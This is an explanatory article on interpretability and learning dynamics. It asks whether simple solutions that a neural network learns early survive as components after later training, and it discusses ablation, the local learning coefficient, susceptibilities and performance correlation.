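# Inherited simple subroutines in neural networks: does early-learned behaviour persist as a cheap component after later training?

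## What it would mean for an early solution to survive

An inherited subroutine is a part of a trained neural network's computation that exists because an earlier stage of training produced it. A network often first learns a simple solution that works for many cases, and later a more complex one that works for nearly all of them. It is less clear what then happens to the simple solution. It might keep running inside the finished network, handling the easy cases with little computation. Later training might also have overwritten it, merged it into something else, or left it in place but unused.

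A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. On each step of training, a program runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is higher when the answers are worse. It also computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes, and uses it to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step, and researchers compare checkpoints to reconstruct how a network developed. Progress is often uneven, and a phase is a stretch of training in which performance and behaviour stay roughly constant, with rapid transitions at either end. To ask whether an early solution survives is usually to ask whether a network that had a working solution in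 one phase still contains it after moving to a better one.

Suppose a network is trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. In 90% of the photographs, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand, so early in training the network can do well by labelling green pictures "cow" and the rest "camel". Later it learns the shapes of the animals and gets the other 10% right too. Does the network still contain the colour rule?

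### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says an early solution has survived could mean that the network has kept the old behaviour, that an identifiable component produces it, that this component is simpler than the rest of the network, or that the component is there because the network learned it early. Each claim needs different evidence.

Behavioural retention means that the later network still gives the earlier network's answers on some inputs, whatever computes them. One can test for it by comparing the answers of an early checkpoint and the final network on the same photographs. The most useful photographs are those the colour rule gets wrong, such as a cow on a beach, because any accurate network would agree with the rule about cows on grass. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that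 networks retained an early linear classifier (one that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold) even after training had fitted every training example. They measured how much of a network's success at predicting the labels the linear classifier's answers account for. Because this measure uses only predictions and labels, two networks that gave the same answers would get the same score even if they computed them differently. The result therefore doesn't show whether the component that produced the early answers survived.

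Showing that a component produces the behaviour requires examining the network's internals. Researchers often call such a component a circuit, which *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines as a subgraph of the network's computation that is sufficient to produce a target behaviour. One way to look for it is probing, in which the researcher trains a small classifier to read some property, such as greenness, from the network's activations, the numbers its units put out while it processes an input. Success shows that the information is present, but information can be present even without training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two features at once. The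 easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, adopt a better standard, which requires that researchers can reliably decode the content and that intervening on it changes the behaviour in the expected way.

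The most common intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove or disable a component and observe how the whole system changes. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) compares this to how neuroscientists once inferred the function of brain regions from injuries. But damage after an ablation does not prove that the network relied on the component. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) explains that a behaviour might develop early and become vestigial, yet be so embedded among parts that generate and cancel information that the network cannot easily recover from its removal. Intervening during training gives stronger evidence. In BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, the experimenters penalised attention (the mechanism by which the model relates one word to another) for following syntactic structure. After 100,000 steps, the model trained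 with the penalty throughout scored 0.67 on a grammar test, compared with 0.74 for ordinary training.

To claim that a component is less complex, one needs a measure of complexity that applies to part of a network, and such measures exist. How much a component stands out is no substitute, because a simple computation can be far more visible than a complex one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that, in the network that had to report an easy and a hard feature, the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only around 5%, although the network computed both reliably.

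The claim of inheritance proper is that the component is there because the network learned it early. This is the hardest claim to establish, because a simple component may be there because it is simple or because its inputs are common. Lampinen and colleagues separated age from simplicity by training the network on the hard feature to convergence before adding the easy one. The gap between the two narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more of the variance. Learning order therefore explained part of the easy feature's dominance, and something about the feature itself explained the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) derives a result in which the most frequent features reduce the gradient that rarer ones receive and so slow their learning. Age and frequency are also hard to separate in practice. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) suggests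 that features which fire in many contexts early in training receive gradient from more positions in the text and are less likely to become inactive when the data change.

Testing for inheritance requires comparing networks with different training histories. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a tightly controlled comparison in which pairs of networks started from identical weights. One network learned task A and then B, the other learned B and then A, and both then received exactly the same final training, batch for batch. Their behaviour converged, but their internal representations did not, at least within the stretch of training that the experiment covered. Training history can therefore leave differences in a network's representations that do not show in its behaviour. This is slightly different from path dependence, which *Path dependence in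 ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. A lasting internal difference is also not enough to establish an inherited subroutine. For that, one would want to find the component in networks that went through the early phase and not in networks that skipped it. Even recognising a component across checkpoints takes work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that representations at two checkpoints may occupy different bases, and that a feature at one has no automatic counterpart at the other.

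A component can also persist from early training without helping the network. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single output class. They turned out to damage performance, though they had seemed like natural units for explaining a network. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that explains these neurons as a vestige of early training, and uses the case to separate what a component computes from why it developed.

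### How old and new computation can share a network

If the colour rule does survive, it has to stand in some relation to the shape detector that came after it.

One possibility is branching, where some inputs go to the old part and the others to the new. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, write the simplest form as

F(x) = F₁(x; w₁) if x is in X₁, and F₂(x; w₂) if x is in X₂,

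with X₁ and X₂ dividing up the inputs and w₁ and w₂ dividing up the weights. They offer it as one possible reason why an agent trained in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, seemed to keep part of its earlier behaviour. They add that a real network would do this only approximately, its output depending much more on certain weights for some inputs than for others. Ablating the old part should then destroy the answers on X₁ and spare the rest. Something must also do the routing, and this makes branching a poor fit for the cows and camels: to know that a photograph is one of the awkward ten, the network would already have to recognise the animal. Branching looks cheap only where telling the cases apart is easier than solving them.

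Another arrangement is addition, F(x) = old(x) + correction(x). The colour rule still contributes a score for every photograph, but the shape detector's score overrides it when the two conflict. A behavioural test may find no trace of the old solution, because the correction hides its mistakes, and ablating the correction would be necessary to expose them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes something close to this in language models. Early in training, the model copies a name that the text has repeated. This hurts its performance, and accuracy falls below chance while the component that later suppresses the copying is still weak. Giving the early model the suppressor's mature parameters moved its behaviour part of the way towards the mature state. Examining only the final checkpoint would miss most of this.

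In composition, F(x) = new(old(x), x), the new part takes the old part's output as an input. For example, a network might use its detection of where the green stops to trace the animal's outline. Ablating the old part would break both the old behaviour and the new one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) hypothesizes that a task emerges in training no later than the tasks built from it. Composition requires this order, but the order alone does not establish composition, because a network that learned every task from scratch, easiest first, would show the same sequence.

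The early solution may also fail to survive as a working part. Under overwriting, later training reuses the weights for something else and the old computation is lost. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes networks that keep their memorising circuits while general ones form and only then eliminate them, so a component that works at one checkpoint may be absent from a later one. Under merging, the early and later solutions become a single computation that treats easy and hard inputs alike. The network retains all the old behaviour, but no division of the weights would recover the old part.

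An early solution can also lie dormant, meaning that its structure stays in the weights but has no effect on the output. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) gives an example in small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry an internal state forward. One network learned task A and then C, and another learned B and then C. By epoch 60,000, the aspects of connectivity that affect the loss had the same values in both networks, but those that do not affect it still differed. One could therefore tell from the weights which task a network had learned first, even though ablating the structure that differs would change nothing on task C.

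### Why solved examples tend to leave a solution alone

The basic reason to expect survival is a piece of arithmetic about the loss. A classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, an example costs L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If z is the correct class's logit, then

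∂L/∂z = −(1 − p).

So the push on that logit has size 1 − p. It is 0.5 when the network is undecided (p = 0.5), 0.1 at p = 0.9, and 0.01 when the example is solved at p = 0.99.

When the colour rule is working well, a hundred of the animal photographs might include ninety typical ones at p = 0.99 and ten awkward ones at p = 0.2. The pushes from the ninety add up to 0.9 in size, and those from the ten add up to 8. The ten photographs that the colour rule gets wrong therefore supply about nine tenths of the pressure to change, though they make up only a tenth of the data. The easiest way for training to respond is to build something for those ten and leave the rest alone.

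*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned to use the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training, weight decay nor a different architecture fixed this. Once the network could classify the examples using one feature, too little gradient remained for it to learn another. An early solution that handles every example is therefore under hardly any pressure to change, but no later solution forms beside it either.

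None of this guarantees that the component survives. A solved example pushes only weakly on the weights it depends on, but other examples still move them. To first order, a training step on the cow on the beach shifts the network's logit for a cow in a meadow in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, which is reliably zero only when the two photographs depend on separate weights. If the shift lowers p on the meadow photograph from 0.99 to 0.9, that photograph's push grows tenfold and training repairs the answer, but not necessarily by restoring the colour rule. If the shape detector can by then recognise a cow in a meadow, nothing in the loss favours restoring the colour rule over letting the shape detector replace it.

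Features keep changing after a network has mastered them. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with an easy and a hard feature, the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Later learning strengthened the early feature in this case, but it could equally have weakened it, because the two features share weights.

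Weight decay acts on every weight, regardless of the training examples. It adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ stands for all the weights and λ sets the strength, so each weight w gets a pull of λw towards zero. With a step size of η, a weight that nothing else holds in place shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ on each step. If ηλ is 0.0001, such a weight keeps about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. A component that does necessary work can survive, because p falls as its weights shrink, and the gradient of the loss then counteracts the decay. This effect is absent for a dormant component and weak for one that duplicates a newer part. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their classifiers without weight decay. Their preliminary experiments suggested that this made little difference, but they were tracking the networks' answers, which can stay the same while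 decay removes one of two components that produce them.

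## Measuring the complexity of part of a network

Showing that a surviving colour rule is simpler than the shape detector beside it requires a measure of complexity for each. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Counting the weights is a poor alternative, because a component can contain thousands that hardly affect the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed the LLC as a complexity measure for neural networks. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

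### Volume near a minimum

Take a network whose weights w* sit at a local minimum of the loss L. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As the tolerance ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as a power of it,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some minima add a factor involving log(1/ε), which leaves λ unchanged.)

With a single weight and L(w) = w², the loss stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. With L(w) = w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. λ is lower when the valley is flatter. At ε = 0.0001, the weight can move 0.1 either way under w⁴, but only 0.01 under w². A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to λ. In a regular model, where the data determine all d parameters, the loss near the minimum looks like a sum of d squares. The settings with loss below ε then fill a ball of radius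 proportional to ε^(1/2), whose volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. A neural network usually has a λ lower than d/2, because many of its weights can change together without changing its output.

The LLC, λ, is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting twice as close to the minimum, because halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ.

A function with low complexity by this measure need not look simple to a person. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function has λ = 1/2, but the lookup table has only λ = 1/16, because the model barely changes when w moves a little away from 0. They admit that the example feels contrived, and suspect that the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made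 functions. Even so, the example is a reason to measure the colour rule's complexity rather than assume it is low.

### When complexities add

Calling a component of a network simple makes sense only if the network's complexity is in some way the sum of the complexities of its parts. This holds when the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a separate set of weights.

Suppose L(u, v) = A(u) + B(v), where A and B both have a minimum of zero. If A and B are each below ε/2, their sum is below ε, and if their sum is below ε, each of them is too. So V(ε) lies between V_A(ε/2)·V_B(ε/2) and V_A(ε)·V_B(ε). Both products scale as ε^(λ_A + λ_B), so λ = λ_A + λ_B.

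A perfectly branching network meets this condition. If the weights w₁ handle the inputs in X₁ and the weights w₂ handle the rest, the average loss is the loss of w₁ times the share of inputs in X₁, plus the loss of w₂ times the remaining share. The shares change the constant c but not the exponents. One could then say, for example, that the old branch has an LLC of 5, the new branch 40, and the whole network 45.

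Adding up the λ values of separate parts fails when the parts interact. If a network adds a correction v to its old output u, the simplest version of the loss is (u + v)², which depends only on the total. The low-loss settings form a strip along the line u = −v, and λ is 1/2. But if v is held fixed, the loss in u alone is a plain square with λ = 1/2, and the same is true for v, so measuring the parts separately gives a total of 1. Separate measurements can also give a total that is too low. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4 at the origin. Moving either weight alone doesn't change the loss as long as the other stays at zero, as if each were a backup for the other, so separate measurements would give 0 for both.

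In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured such interactions in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on the task of closing nested brackets. They displaced two components together and subtracted the effects of displacing each alone. The curvature of the remainder tracked how much the effect of ablating both components differed from the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. It is therefore worth measuring an old component and its suspected replacement as a pair as well as separately.

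### Why simple solutions should come first

The LLC matters for learning because of its place in Watanabe's free energy formula. A Bayesian learner has a posterior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, which gives more probability to settings that fit the data. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its share of this probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. For a region around a minimum with loss L and complexity λ, and with n training examples,

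F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Low free energy means high probability. The cost of errors grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with log n, so a simple but inaccurate solution can dominate when data are few and lose out later. If the complex solution has a loss lower by δL and an LLC higher by δλ, the two are level at the sample size n* for which

n*/log n* = δλ/δL.

With δλ = 20 and δL = 0.1, the ratio is 200 and n* is about 1,457. At n = 500, the simple solution's extra errors add 50 units to its free energy relative to the complex solution, but its lower complexity subtracts 20 × log 500, or about 124. At n = 5,000, the errors add 500 and the lower complexity subtracts about 170. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The odds in favour of the complex solution are several thousand to one just 100 examples after n*. These figures leave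 out lower-order terms, including the prior (the distribution over weights before any data), which can delay or prevent a switch.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the policy's regret G is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own expected return. The paper gives a policy with weights w a probability proportional to exp(−nG_n(w)) times the prior, where G_n is an estimate of the regret from n recorded episodes. Earlier versions of the policy may have produced these episodes, so each episode is weighted by its probability under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Regret then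 replaces loss in the formula, which becomes F ≈ nG + λ log n.

The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail in a game with dice, where a lucky episode can earn more than the best expected return. The assumption ensures that an optimal policy has an estimated regret of exactly zero on every sample, so chance can't make it look worse than it is. For a local minimum that is not optimal, as an early policy would be, the theorem needs a further condition on how noisy the regret estimates are nearby, which must be checked case by case. A version of the theorem that uses the true regret instead of the estimate doesn't need this condition.

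### A posterior has no memory of training order

The formula predicts that simple solutions come before complex ones, but not that a complex solution will contain the earlier simple one.

The posterior depends on the examples only through their average loss, which is the same in any order. Two Bayesian learners given the same 5,000 photographs finish with identical posteriors, even if one starts with the typical photographs and the other with the awkward ones. If a learner's posterior was concentrated on the colour rule at n = 500, its probability has moved to another region of weight space by n = 5,000, and the free energy of that region is the same as if the posterior had never been concentrated on that rule.

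Reinforcement learning complicates this a little because earlier policies partly determined the data. The reweighting still makes the estimate correct on average, whichever policies produced the episodes. Early policies can affect the noise in the estimate, but they do not leave a component behind.

A Bayesian learner could still end up with something that looks inherited. Suppose two solutions classify all the photographs equally well. One has a colour branch with λ = 5 and a shape branch with λ = 40, and the other uses a single computation with λ = 60. At n = 10,000, the branching solution's free energy is lower by 15 × log 10,000, or about 138, so it takes nearly all the probability. The final network would use a simple component for the easy cases because that is the least complex way to classify all the photographs. If a single computation with λ = 30 could classify them equally well,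 the same formula would favour that instead. A simple component for easy inputs is therefore compatible with inheritance, but a learner with no memory could also produce one.

Gradient training depends on its history, because each step starts from the weights that the last one left. Elliott and colleagues call characterising how the posterior relates to the dynamics of SGD an open challenge, and use the theory to generate predictions to test. They contrast their account, in which a transition can change the underlying algorithm, with the common view that training refines earlier policies and adds to them. The free energy formula can't supply an argument for inheritance, so any such argument must come from how gradient descent moves through weight space, or from experiments.

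### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample settings near w* and see how much worse they are on average. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where L_n is the loss on n examples, β = 1/log n, and E is an average over settings with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The term with γ keeps the samples near w*.

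The one-weight examples show why this works. If γ is left out and the loss is w², the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss equals this variance, so λ̂ = 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4. Both values agree with the volume calculation.

To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

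1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch.
3. Move the weights by (s/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L(w)] plus random noise of variance s, where s is the step size.
4. Record the loss and repeat, usually for thousands of steps.
5. Discard the early part of the run, in which the loss is still rising, average the rest, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and for which theorists have worked out the exact value. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No exact value is available for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they recommend comparing estimates between very similar networks rather than relying on a single estimate.

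If the sampler's steps are too small or its run is too short, the loss never levels off and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the run is unstable and the estimate is too high. The estimate can be negative if w* is not a minimum and the sampler finds a lower loss nearby. A larger γ helps prevent this, but if γ is too large it outweighs the loss and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the standard choice of γ let the sampler move each weight by several times its size, which changed the model's predictions. When γ was large enough to preserve the predictions, only the effect of the prior remained.

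They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions hardly change, and worked out what the estimate should be if the loss were exactly quadratic there. A direction with curvature μ contributes

(1/2) · τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ),

where τ plays the role of nβ and r is the typical distance that the prior allows. A strongly curved direction contributes nearly 1/2. But a direction with τr²μ = 1 contributes 1/4, the same as a true w⁴ direction, so the number alone can't tell a flat-bottomed valley from a shallow one.

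This is a problem for anyone looking for an early solution, because the network has mostly solved the inputs that solution handles. The curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If a weight moves the logit one for one and τr² = 100, it contributes 0.48 to the estimate on undecided examples but only 0.25 on solved ones. The colour rule could therefore look half as complex as another component with the same structure just because the network's predictions are more confident on the inputs the rule handles. An estimate that falls late in training may likewise reflect growing confidence rather than a simpler computation.

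### One component, one kind of input

An LLC for the whole network doesn't show where the complexity is. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC lets only the weights in a chosen component vary. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen set of inputs instead of the training distribution. Both can be estimated with the same sampler, by discarding the part of each step that would move the other weights in the first case and by drawing batches from the chosen inputs in the second. One can also combine the two to measure, for example, how tightly photographs of cows on grass constrain a particular layer.

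They applied this to the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) of a two-layer language model. Heads with a low refined LLC at the end of training mostly followed simple rules. Some matched brackets, and induction heads found an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicted whatever came next there. Heads with a high refined LLC had memorised many common word sequences, and the more they had memorised, the higher their LLC. So at least in this model, the measure agreed with an ordinary sense of complexity. However, two components can have similar complexity values while doing different work. Two induction heads had almost the same value on the general data, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code, and ablations confirmed that it did more with punctuation and structure.

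Wang and colleagues also used the method to track an early solution through training. They trained a one-layer model, which can predict only simple word sequences, and measured the refined LLC on text it generated. Early in training, the values on this text resembled those on ordinary text. Around when the two-layer model began to outperform a one-layer one, they became lower than those on ordinary text in all the heads. The researchers interpreted this as a relative loss of information about simple sequences, and inspection of individual heads supported this. At step 8,500, one first-layer head was completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but by the end of training it was helping to match brackets. Another first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases like "years ago" until a second-layer head replaced it in that role. The first-layer head then predicted "ago" only as the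 ending of words such as "Santiago". The model's predictions alone would not have shown that a different component now produced the same behaviour.

An inherited component should have a low refined LLC on the inputs that the early solution handled, and the value should stay fairly steady from the early phase to the end of training. But the refined LLC is also near zero for a component that has gone dormant or whose work a backup can do. The researcher also has to choose the component in advance, usually a layer or a head, and an early solution may be spread over several of these. Wang and colleagues add that w* should be a minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and that they trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. Restricting the data makes w* even less likely to be a minimum, because weights that balance easy inputs against hard ones are usually not at a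 minimum for the easy inputs alone. The sampler can then lower the loss by moving towards a minimum for those inputs.

### How a component responds to a change in the data

A susceptibility measures how a component responds when one kind of input becomes slightly more common. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines it for small language models, and Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning in their study of the gridworld agent. Let φ_C(w) be the rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only the weights in component C change. *Patterning* (2026) calls this the loss contribution of the component. Its average over the sampled settings, multiplied by nβ, estimates the refined LLC. Suppose the data is now a mixture of (1 − h) parts of the original distribution and h parts of the chosen inputs, whose loss is L¹. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes with h,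 divided by nβ.

One might expect to need a new round of sampling for every kind of input. But the samples have probability proportional to exp(−nβL), and differentiating this with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ(L¹ − L). The result is a covariance under the original data:

χ_C = −Cov(φ_C, L¹ − L).

A single SGLD run is therefore enough. At each step one records the loss the component has added and the loss on each kind of input, and then checks which of these rise and fall together.

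To see what the sign of the susceptibility means, suppose that the typical photographs, 90% of the data, depend only on the weight w₁ and the awkward ones, the other 10%, depend only on w₂, so that L = 0.9w₁² + 0.1w₂². With the original data, nβ times the average of φ for w₁ is 0.5. If the share of typical photographs rises to 91%, the data constrain w₁ more tightly and this value drops to 0.495. If their share falls to 81%, the value rises to 0.556. So the susceptibility of w₁ is slightly negative for the typical photographs, which depend on it, and strongly positive for the awkward ones, which don't.

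Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive susceptibility as a sign that the change in the data would increase the component's effective complexity, and a negative one as a sign of a decrease. They say that the susceptibility agrees to leading order with the rate of change of the refined LLC. This interpretation would mislead in the example just given, because the true LLC of w₁ is 1/2 in every mixture, and the mixtures differ in how tightly the data constrain the weight. The size of the response also depends on how common the inputs are. Typical photographs already make up 90% of the data, so adding more of them changes little. If an early solution was good at the most common inputs, a difference in susceptibility between those inputs and the rest may come from their frequency rather than from a component the network has kept.

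Susceptibilities are still useful for finding structure. Each input gets one value per component, and the network may process inputs with similar values in similar ways. If a subroutine is inherited, the inputs that the early solution handled could form a group whose values stay distinct from those of other inputs through later phases. This would suggest that the network processes the group differently even when it answers all inputs equally well, but it would not show that the computation for the group is simpler or was learned early.

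The grouping depends on the sampling method. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) replaced the sampled posterior with plain Gaussian noise in Pythia-14M, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1B. A clustering algorithm then found 288 groups instead of 510, and a single direction accounted for 87% of the variation instead of 71%, so the components were harder to tell apart. The shape of the loss around the weights therefore provides information that random perturbation does not, so a badly tuned sampler could hide a group or merge it with its neighbours.

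### Curvature, compression and decomposition

The trace of the Hessian is a quicker measure. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace adds up the curvature along all the weights. The trace needs no sampler and can be computed for a single component or a single kind of input. But it depends only on the curvature exactly at w*. At w = 0, the loss w² has a trace of 2, while w⁴ has a trace of 0, the same as for a weight that has no effect. A trace near zero for an old component could therefore mean that the component no longer affects the loss, or that it does but the loss is very flat around w*. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) includes a small example in which susceptibilities detect a direction of error that the Hessian misses.

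The trace also changes when the same network is written in different coordinates. If w = 10v, the loss w² becomes 100v², whose trace is 200 instead of 2. In networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output the same. The old component's trace could therefore fall between two checkpoints because of a change of scale. Lau and colleagues prove that such changes do not affect the LLC. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change c in V(ε) ≈ cε^λ but not λ.

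The proof covers the exact LLC but not its estimate, because the sampler's pull towards w* depends on distance in the chosen coordinates. With τr² = 1, the quadratic formula of Ji and colleagues gives 0.33 for w² and 0.50 for 100v², although these are the same function in different coordinates. Ji and colleagues scale each displacement by the typical size of the weights in its matrix, which removes this discrepancy when a whole matrix is rescaled.

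The Hessian trace and the refined LLC agree in part. In the two-layer language model of Wang and colleagues, the trace showed some of the transitions between stages but did not show the one between learning common word sequences and developing heads that attend to the previous word. It also kept rising late in training, after the LLC had mostly stopped. Ji and colleagues compared the trace of the Fisher information, a closely related measure, with the effects of ablating components of Pythia-1B across 154 checkpoints. Changes in the two had a median rank correlation of 0.51, but largely because both followed a trend common to the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. But it did not follow the growth of components that were already part of the bracket-matching circuit, so it may be of little use for telling whether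 an old component is still gaining or losing importance.

Compression makes the same idea more concrete. We round a component's weights to an increasingly coarse grid until the loss has risen by ε, then count the bits that remain. Under the loss w², the grid spacing must be about ε^(1/2), which takes (1/2)log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, or 6.6 bits at ε = 0.0001. Under w⁴ it takes half as many. This method doesn't use SGLD, so it would be a good check on whether a low LLC for the colour rule comes from the sampler settings. But any particular compression method gives only an upper limit on the number of bits needed, because another method might need fewer. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², rounding u and v separately stores both weights precisely when only their sum matters. Plain rounding on a fixed grid also depends on the scale of the weights, as the Hessian trace does.

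All these measures require choosing the component first, whereas parameter decomposition tries to find the components. It writes the trained weights as a sum, w* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_k, and searches for pieces that together reproduce the network, with each piece as simple as possible and only a few mattering for any one input. If the colour rule has survived as a separate part, one piece might matter for cows on grass and not for cows on beaches, even if its weights were scattered over several layers. One could then decompose an early checkpoint and look for the same piece there. However, the search favours splitting the network into simple pieces that are active on few inputs, so it may cut a merged computation in two, and the place of the cut can depend on how strongly complexity is penalised. A simple piece that appears at only one setting of that penalty would be poor evidence that the network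 contains a simple part.

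## Simple predictors that remain inside classifiers and language models

In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks retain an early linear classifier, but this finding describes only the networks' answers. Later work on language models looked for the parts that produce such answers.

### Performance correlation

The measure they introduced, performance correlation, counts bits of information about the correct label. Let Y be the label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount by which knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y. The conditional version, I(F;Y|L), is the further reduction that F gives to someone who already knows L. Performance correlation is the difference,

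μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

which is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. It cannot exceed I(L;Y), the linear classifier's own information about the label.

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, half of animals and half of objects. A linear classifier labels 80 correctly, and three networks each label 90 correctly. Each model makes half its mistakes on animals and half on objects.

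| Network | Both right | Only linear classifier right | Only network right | Both wrong | μ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.26 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 0.17 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.08 |

The label has 1 bit of uncertainty before any prediction is known. Knowing the linear classifier's prediction reduces this to 0.72 bits, so I(L;Y) is 0.28. Knowing a network's prediction instead reduces it to 0.47 bits, so I(F;Y) is 0.53. Network A agrees with the linear classifier on 90 photographs, and their shared prediction is right on 80 of these, which leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty. On the 10 where they disagree, the network is always right, so no uncertainty remains. The average over all 100 photographs is 0.45 bits, so network A's prediction removes 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27 bits more than the linear classifier's prediction alone, and μ = 0.53 − 0.27 = 0.26.

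Network A correctly classifies every photograph that the linear classifier gets right, and its μ is close to the maximum of 0.28. Network C makes all its mistakes on photographs that the linear classifier gets right. Network B's mistakes are unrelated to the linear classifier's, but its μ is 0.17 because two fairly accurate classifiers often agree anyway.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured μ on one task with handwritten digits, two with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and one artificial task. Until a network matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for most of what the network had learned. The network then kept improving, but μ levelled off near I(L;Y) and stayed there as training error fell to zero.

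A null model controls for chance agreement. It carries the same information about the label as the linear classifier but makes its mistakes at random. On one CIFAR task, the linear classifier accounted for 0.80 of the network's information and the null model for 0.31, so the network had learned something specifically linear. These figures come from the end of the linear phase, so they support the claim about what networks learn first but not the claim that networks keep it.

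The plateau in μ is the evidence that the network keeps the linear classifier, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. μ also equals I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F). If a network makes no test mistakes, the linear classifier adds no information about the label beyond the network's answer, so I(L;Y|F) is zero and μ equals I(L;Y) whatever the network did earlier. The plateau is therefore informative only to the extent that the network still makes mistakes. An 18-layer network trained on one of the CIFAR tasks classified over 90% of test images correctly, so μ can still be informative there, but only slightly.

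They used this larger network to test whether the pattern extends beyond linear classifiers. Smaller networks with two, four and six layers each accounted for most of the larger network's success up to some point in training, after which their contributions levelled off one after another. These phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. Because they had trained the smaller networks to imitate the finished larger one, the result shows that simple approximations to the final network appeared early and lasted.

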